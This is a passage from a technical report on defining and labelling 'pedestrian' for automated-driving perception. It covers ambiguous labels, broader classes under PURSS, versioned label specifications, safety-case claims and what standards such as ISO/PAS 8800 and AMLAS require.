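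Schwirten and colleagues tested the more drastic remedy of deleting the most ambiguous objects from the training data. Using EuroCity Persons, they trained one detector on all the data and another without the objects whose ambiguity score was 0.65 or higher. With 11 labellers, that limit would remove an object with a 7–4 split and keep one with an 8–3 split.

The benchmark's official test labels are not public, so the researchers tested on its validation set. They used the complete set, a version without objects scoring above 0.65, and a version without objects scoring above 0.5. They also reported results for four groups of people, defined by height in the image and by how much of the person was hidden. The main measure was the log-average miss rate, which summarises how many people a detector misses at different rates of false detections, so lower is better.

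The detector trained without the ambiguous objects did better on the "reasonable", "small" and "all" groups, but worse on the "occluded" group, in which 40 to 80 per cent of each person is hidden. The researchers attribute the worse result to the strong correlation between ambiguity and occlusion. Removing ambiguous objects had disproportionately removed occluded people, so the detector had fewer examples of them to learn from.

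The improvement in the other groups came mainly from fewer false detections, while the share of people found fell slightly in every test. Standard scores can rise even when a detector finds fewer people. In a constructed example, one detector finds 900 of 1,000 people and reports 100 false ones, while another finds 890 and reports 60 false ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of people found, is 0.90 for the first detector and 0.91 for the second. But the second misses ten more people, and it is the worse choice if those ten are stepping out from behind parked cars.

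The experiment also provides little evidence about conflicting readings of "pedestrian", because the ambiguity scores were a model's estimates of how ambiguous it was whether an object was a human being. A clearly visible man on a scooter would stay in the training data even if labellers were evenly split between "pedestrian" and "rider". The researchers relied on an unpublished manuscript to support the accuracy of the estimates, and tested only one dataset and one type of detector. Training for 100 more epochs (passes through the data) did not change how the detectors compared.

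Removing ambiguous objects from the test set improved every measure for both detectors. Suppose a detector finds 855 of the 900 clear cases of people in a test and 40 of the 100 ambiguous ones. Its score is 89.5 per cent with the ambiguous cases and 95 per cent without them, but it would still miss the same people on the road. A team may report the two groups separately, but it shouldn't present the higher figure as an improvement in the system.

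Schwirten and colleagues recommend four steps, with deleting data last. The first three are looking for gaps in the labelling guide, measuring ambiguity, and inspecting examples to see which kinds of object have high ambiguity scores. If labellers disagree about objects that look obvious, the guide may need changing. If most of the high-scoring objects are partly hidden people, the team would do better to collect more recordings of them.

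### Keeping the doubt, or reporting a broader class

Soft labels keep every object and the votes it received. They suit visual ambiguity well. If 6 of 10 labellers see a person in a dark shape, a detector trained on that share can learn to assign intermediate confidence to similar shapes, and the car can slow down.

When labellers have conflicting readings of "pedestrian", an even split over the man on the scooter reflects that conflict, not a 50 per cent chance that he is a pedestrian. A detector trained on such labels might give both "pedestrian" and "rider" a score of 0.5. If the system only reports classes that score at least 0.6, it reports neither, even though every labeller saw a person. The team should therefore store each labeller group's votes separately and train the system to recognise the person independently of the disputed class.

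*PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, proposes a way for the vehicle to act while its perception is uncertain. It extends the RSS rules to deliberately imprecise descriptions of the world. The perception system replaces a single value with a range and a specific class with a broader one, chosen so that the description contains the true state with a set level of confidence. The vehicle may then take only actions that are safe for every state the description covers.

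In the researchers' example, the system measures the speed of the car in front as 30 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. The range is 29 to 31 at 68 per cent confidence and 28 to 32 at 95 per cent. The wider range at a higher confidence level makes the vehicle keep a longer distance, since the car in front may be slower than measured.

For the man on the scooter, the broader class could be "person", covering both pedestrians and riders. The safe actions are then those that the two classes have in common:

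Safe(person) = Safe(pedestrian) ∩ Safe(rider)

In the two situations at the start of this section, one class allowed the car to continue and the other required it to slow down. If the system uses the class "person" instead, the car slows down in both situations. PURSS addresses doubt about the true state, but the scooter rider's class has no true state as long as stakeholders disagree about it. They agree that he is a person, so the system can attach a meaningful level of confidence to that.

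How well a broader class works depends on the movements it covers. In Tempe, a class that included vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians could have kept the system from constantly switching the woman's classification and losing her earlier positions. But the car might still have continued if crossing the road was not an expected movement for any of the three.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that more cautious behaviour may slow the vehicle's progress, and leave the question of how to balance caution and progress to future work. A car that treats everyone near the road as both a pedestrian and a cyclist may brake so often that it endangers the traffic behind it. The method also depends on well-calibrated confidence, meaning that ranges given at 95 per cent confidence contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. In the slides, Czarnecki wrote that developers could not yet assure machine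 learning to the level that collision avoidance requires.

### Negotiating revisions and keeping versions

Several of these remedies change the definition, and the parties who rely on it may want different changes. A labelling supplier may prefer a rule that is quick to apply, while a planning developer wants to know how fast people can move. For benchmarks that describe city streets, Mushkani proposes that the people affected negotiate the categories and publish each revision as a new version. The record of each revision should include a version number, the changes, the reasons for them and the stakeholders who took part.

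Adapted to the scooter rule, with two further entries, a constructed record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.4, replacing 1.3 |
| Change | A person standing on a kick scooter is now a pedestrian, with an expected speed of up to 6 metres per second |
| Reason | The traffic code includes these people, and walking speed led to late braking in simulation |
| Participants | Planning developer, two labellers, type-approval specialist, wheelchair user |
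| Expected effect | Less disagreement about scooter riders, and no change for other people |
| Existing labels | Software derives the new class from the recorded device for 1,200 people |

The team can test whether a revision has the expected effect by labelling again. Agreement between labellers need not rise, because a revision may have another purpose, such as matching the law. In the example, labellers could apply both versions of the rule to 300 objects. If 40 scooter riders change class, the new rule is working as intended, but if three cyclists change too, its wording covers more than the team intended.

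Negotiation doesn't determine who has the final say, and Mushkani leaves open the questions of authority, representation and cost. In a vehicle project, the law settles some of these questions, since a manufacturer can't change a regulator's definition by negotiating with the other parties. Where the parties still disagree, Mushkani allows them to keep several sets of categories. This takes little extra work if attributes have been recorded, because software can produce each set from the same labels.

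The team should record which version of the specification it used for each label and test result. A detector's miss rate can rise simply because the class now includes scooter riders, and without version numbers, someone comparing the old and new results would think the detector had become worse. The team should also score the same detector under both versions before comparing the new result with earlier ones.

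## Recording the evidence for a safety assessor

The comparison, the review and the labelling study leave a team with many tables, forms and labels. A safety assessor, who should be independent of the team, has to decide what they prove. The developer therefore writes a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads", into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each.

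### Four claims about a concept

For a concept such as "pedestrian", the safety case needs at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What the assessor should probe |
|---|---|---|
| The team compared the definitions in force | Dated copies of the documents, and the table of cases | Is a document missing, such as a traffic code or a benchmark's scoring rules? |
| Borderline cases have agreed verdicts | Original review forms, and the log of open cases | Did reviewers agree before the meeting, and for the same reasons? |
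| The labels follow those verdicts | The guide version for each batch of labels, and an independent check | Could the check have found people whom labellers put in another class? |
| Risk justifies the remaining differences | The ranking, and the vehicle's actions under each reading | Has the planning software changed since the team made the ranking? |

The assessor should begin with the comparison, because the other claims depend on it. If the reviewers could not settle a case, the developer has to defend it under the claim about risk.

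These claims fit into an argument that many teams already use. It comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that Borg and colleagues applied to SMIRK. Its top claim about data is that they are sufficient, which is supported by two further claims that the data requirements are adequate for building a safe model and that the data meet them. The comparison and the verdicts support the claim that the requirements are adequate, and the label check shows whether the data meet them. AMLAS also requires a justification for every discrepancy between the data and the requirements, and the risk ranking fits naturally there.

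The safety case should use one definition of "pedestrian" throughout. Otherwise, a developer might use a miss rate measured on a benchmark to support a claim about people the benchmark leaves out. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a British group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, places an ontology (a set of defined terms) beside its claims.

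### One claim written out for "pedestrian"

This constructed claim continues the example of the guide revision that made people on kick scooters pedestrians.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The labels for people standing on kick scooters without a motor follow version 1.4 of the concept specification |
| Verdict | These people are pedestrians, with an expected speed of up to 6 metres per second |
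| Data | 1,200 people with a recorded kick scooter, and 50,000 people with no recorded device |
| Evidence | Two labellers from outside the project checked 300 of the 1,200, chosen at random, and found 3 wrong labels |
| Acceptance limit | At most 5 per cent of the labels may be wrong; the team set this limit before the check |
| Counter-argument | The check covered only people whose scooter the original labellers had noticed |

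The error rate in the sample is 1 per cent, and the upper limit of the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 2.9 per cent, so the evidence seems to support the claim. But if a labeller overlooks a scooter and records no device, the software derives the class "pedestrian", which happens to be correct, and omits the higher expected speed.

To test the counter-argument, the team checks 500 of the 50,000 people with no recorded device and finds 2 on scooters. At that rate, 0.4 per cent, the whole group contains about 200 scooter riders, which means the original labellers missed about one in seven of all scooter riders. The interval for the estimate of 200 runs from about 55 to 720, so the true share could be much higher.

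The claim fails as written. The developer could limit it to people with a recorded scooter, but the car will also meet riders whose scooters were not recorded. It would be better to search the recordings for people labelled as on foot who move faster than a walker, and check those labels again. The safety case should keep the first result and the counter-argument, so that the assessor can see why the team did the second search.

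### What standards and guidance require

ISO 21448 covers hazards in systems that work as designed, including those caused by an insufficient specification. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products.

ISO sells its standards, so a reader without a copy depends on previews, catalogue entries and other people's accounts. "Paywalled" in the table means that these sources aren't enough to answer the question.

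| Document | Defined concept | Check of labelling consistency | Agreement statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Paywalled | Paywalled | Paywalled |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requires traceable dataset requirements; any rule on concepts is paywalled | Requires dataset verification; any rule on consistency is paywalled | Paywalled |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Paywalled | Paywalled | Paywalled |
| UL 4600 | Public description is silent | Public description covers data integrity but is silent on labelling | Public description covers metrics but names none |
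| AMLAS | Data stage is silent | Recommended where labelling is not trivial | Data stage names none |

#### ISO 21448

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and two other engineers at the car supplier Bosch explain how ISO 21448 connects a weakness in a system to an accident. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which produces a wrong output and may lead to hazardous behaviour. For the man on the kick scooter, the insufficiency could be a model trained on conflicting labels, and the trigger his appearance in front of the car. The wrong output might be a predicted speed that is too low, which makes the car brake late.

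The Bosch engineers' list of safety concerns includes deviations between what developers intend, what they specify and what they build. Conceptual uncertainty belongs on that list because two stakeholders can approve the same specification while intending different things. The engineers also report that clause 11 of the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. A list of known borderline cases is not enough on its own for this validation.

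#### ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a free publication for BSI, the British standards body, sets out many of the standard's requirements. Developers must define a life cycle for each dataset, analyse how gaps in the dataset could violate a safety requirement, and trace the dataset requirements to the safety requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also emphasises this traceability. A team could record the conflict over scooter riders as a gap in the dataset and the revised guide as the countermeasure.

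The concept specification needs to be among the inputs used to derive AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. The concept specification would fit in one of them, the definition of the input space, which covers the situations and sensor data that the system must handle. Another is the list of insufficiencies that developers find during operation, which could include new borderline cases.

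Hawkins applies the standard to a detector for traffic signs, an easier concept than "pedestrian". The classes come from British regulations. The developers start with about 52,000 German images covering 43 classes of sign and remove the signs not used on British roads. Labellers receive training, and someone checks a random sample of their boxes. The example includes no comparison of the classes that different labellers choose, although Hawkins warns that errors become more likely as a labelling team grows and its practices vary.

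In the example, a data requirement specifies equal numbers of every sign in the regulations, but the dataset contains too few warnings about particular wild animals. The developers merge these signs into one class to balance the data. That may be harmless, but it changes the concept, so the safety case should show the assessor that the car would respond the same way to all the merged signs.

ISO/PAS 8800 is unlikely to set a universal minimum for kappa or alpha. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied, and change too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. The standard instead supports an argument specific to each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets. The paper rejects this assumption for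 Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions but may hand control back to the driver. A team therefore has to derive and defend its own limit, such as the 5 per cent in the constructed claim.

#### ISO/IEC 5259 and UL 4600

Citing ISO/IEC 5259 in a safety case doesn't show that anyone compared readings of "pedestrian". BSI's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the catalogue entry for part 3 of the standard, describes requirements and guidance for a data quality system but mentions neither concept definitions nor agreement between labellers. Companies interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues often combined such standards with their own rules. They used measures such as Cohen's kappa, but found agreement on edge cases hard to measure because those cases have no definitive right answer.

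UL 4600 sets out topics that a safety case must address. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists data integrity, metrics and risk analysis among them. The four claims could go under these headings, but the list doesn't explain how to test whether labellers share a concept.

#### AMLAS

AMLAS is free to read and gives the most practical detail about labels. Its data requirements must cover accuracy, and its example is a system that has to locate every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. Labellers record the part of the person closest to the roadway, but the example doesn't define who is a pedestrian. The label's position can also depend on that definition. The closest part of a wheelchair user may be the footrest, so labellers need to know whether the chair counts as part of the pedestrian.

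Where labels require a consensus of opinion, AMLAS recommends a documented process for keeping them consistent. Its example of possible evidence for accuracy is at least three people agreeing on each label in satellite images of bush fires. This evidence supports the claim about labels but not the claim about verdicts, because agreement doesn't show that a reading is right. AMLAS also warns that a reused dataset may need further label checks for its new purpose, even if its documentation describes how people labelled it.

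The guidance cites a medical study in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when its labels came from three retinal specialists resolving their differences than when they came from a majority vote by the same three. This supports discussing borderline cases before deciding them. But unlike the presence of an eye disease, the class of a man on a scooter depends partly on what stakeholders decide.

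Guidance outside the vehicle industry can be just as general. *Statement 16*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, recommends a naming scheme, a taxonomy, and quality control to make labels more consistent.

### Signs of a poor assessment

An assessor can learn a lot by tracing ten borderline cases through the records. If one case is a man on a scooter, for example, the assessor should be able to follow it from the document comparison through the review forms, the decision, the rule in the guide and the labels to the test result. If a step is missing, the assessor knows which claim lacks evidence.

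- The safety case gives one agreement figure for the whole dataset. Clear cases can hide complete disagreement about a rare group, so the assessor should request the votes for each borderline case, separated by the document that labellers used. Abrecht and colleagues give a similar warning about average detector scores.
- No regulator or tester took part in the review, and nobody who knows their rules took their place. The assessor should look at the roles on the original forms, because a list of people invited to the meeting doesn't show who judged the cases.
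- The team changed the guide but not the labels. The assessor should request a table that gives the guide version for every batch.
- The team removed contested objects from the test set. The assessor should obtain the list of removed objects and the detector's score on them.

Changes to the labelling guide are known to cause problems. Participants told Saeeda and colleagues that labelling teams often had to adapt to new requirements without updated documents or proper training. A head of research said that his organisation couldn't trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. In a hypothetical dataset, 60,000 people are labelled under version 1.3 of a guide and 40,000 under version 1.4, and 1 per cent of each group are riding kick scooters. If only version 1.4 counts these riders as pedestrians, 600 of them have the old class and 400 have the new one. In a test set with the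 same mixture, a detector that follows version 1.4 perfectly would be marked wrong on 60 per cent of the scooter riders.

The assessor should also compare the planned checks with those that took place. One company in the interviews cut its manual checks from 10 to 5 per cent of the labels because it was short of time. A quality plan written before the cut would overstate the share of labels checked.

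### When to reopen the assessment

A verdict can become outdated even if nobody edits the specification. ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and the Bosch engineers report that clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field. Some events should reopen the assessment immediately, before the next scheduled review.

| Event | Example | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
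| New kind of personal vehicle | People begin to ride electric unicycles | Review the new case, label recordings of it and compare the vehicle's actions |
| New market | A developer brings a car from Germany to Britain | Add the local law and test protocols to the comparison, and find a local reviewer |
| Changed law | A regulator makes electric scooter riders pedestrians | Revise the verdict, derive the new classes and check the risk ranking |
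| Revised guide | A new rule changes the class of people on kick scooters | Relabel the affected people and score the detector under both versions |
| Field incident | A car brakes late for a person lying in the road | Find the reading behind the labels and software, and look for similar cases |

A developer can't rely on the car to report a new case. Abrecht and colleagues note that developers did not foresee electric scooter riders and that many datasets lack them, so a detector would generally classify them as pedestrians. The car would then record an ordinary pedestrian, perhaps with high confidence, and nobody would have a reason to check the record.

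People therefore need to examine a random sample of recordings as well as the ones the software flags. If one person in 2,000 uses a new device, a sample of 6,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one user. Developers can't detect changes in the law this way, so someone has to be responsible for following amendments in every market.

The team also needs a rule for what the cars do while it reassesses the concept. If the new case could lead to a serious collision, the developer can restrict the operational design domain, for example by keeping the cars off streets where electric unicycles are common. If the planning software already handles the broader class "person" safely at the speeds these riders reach, the cars may be able to keep operating while the reviewers decide on a name.
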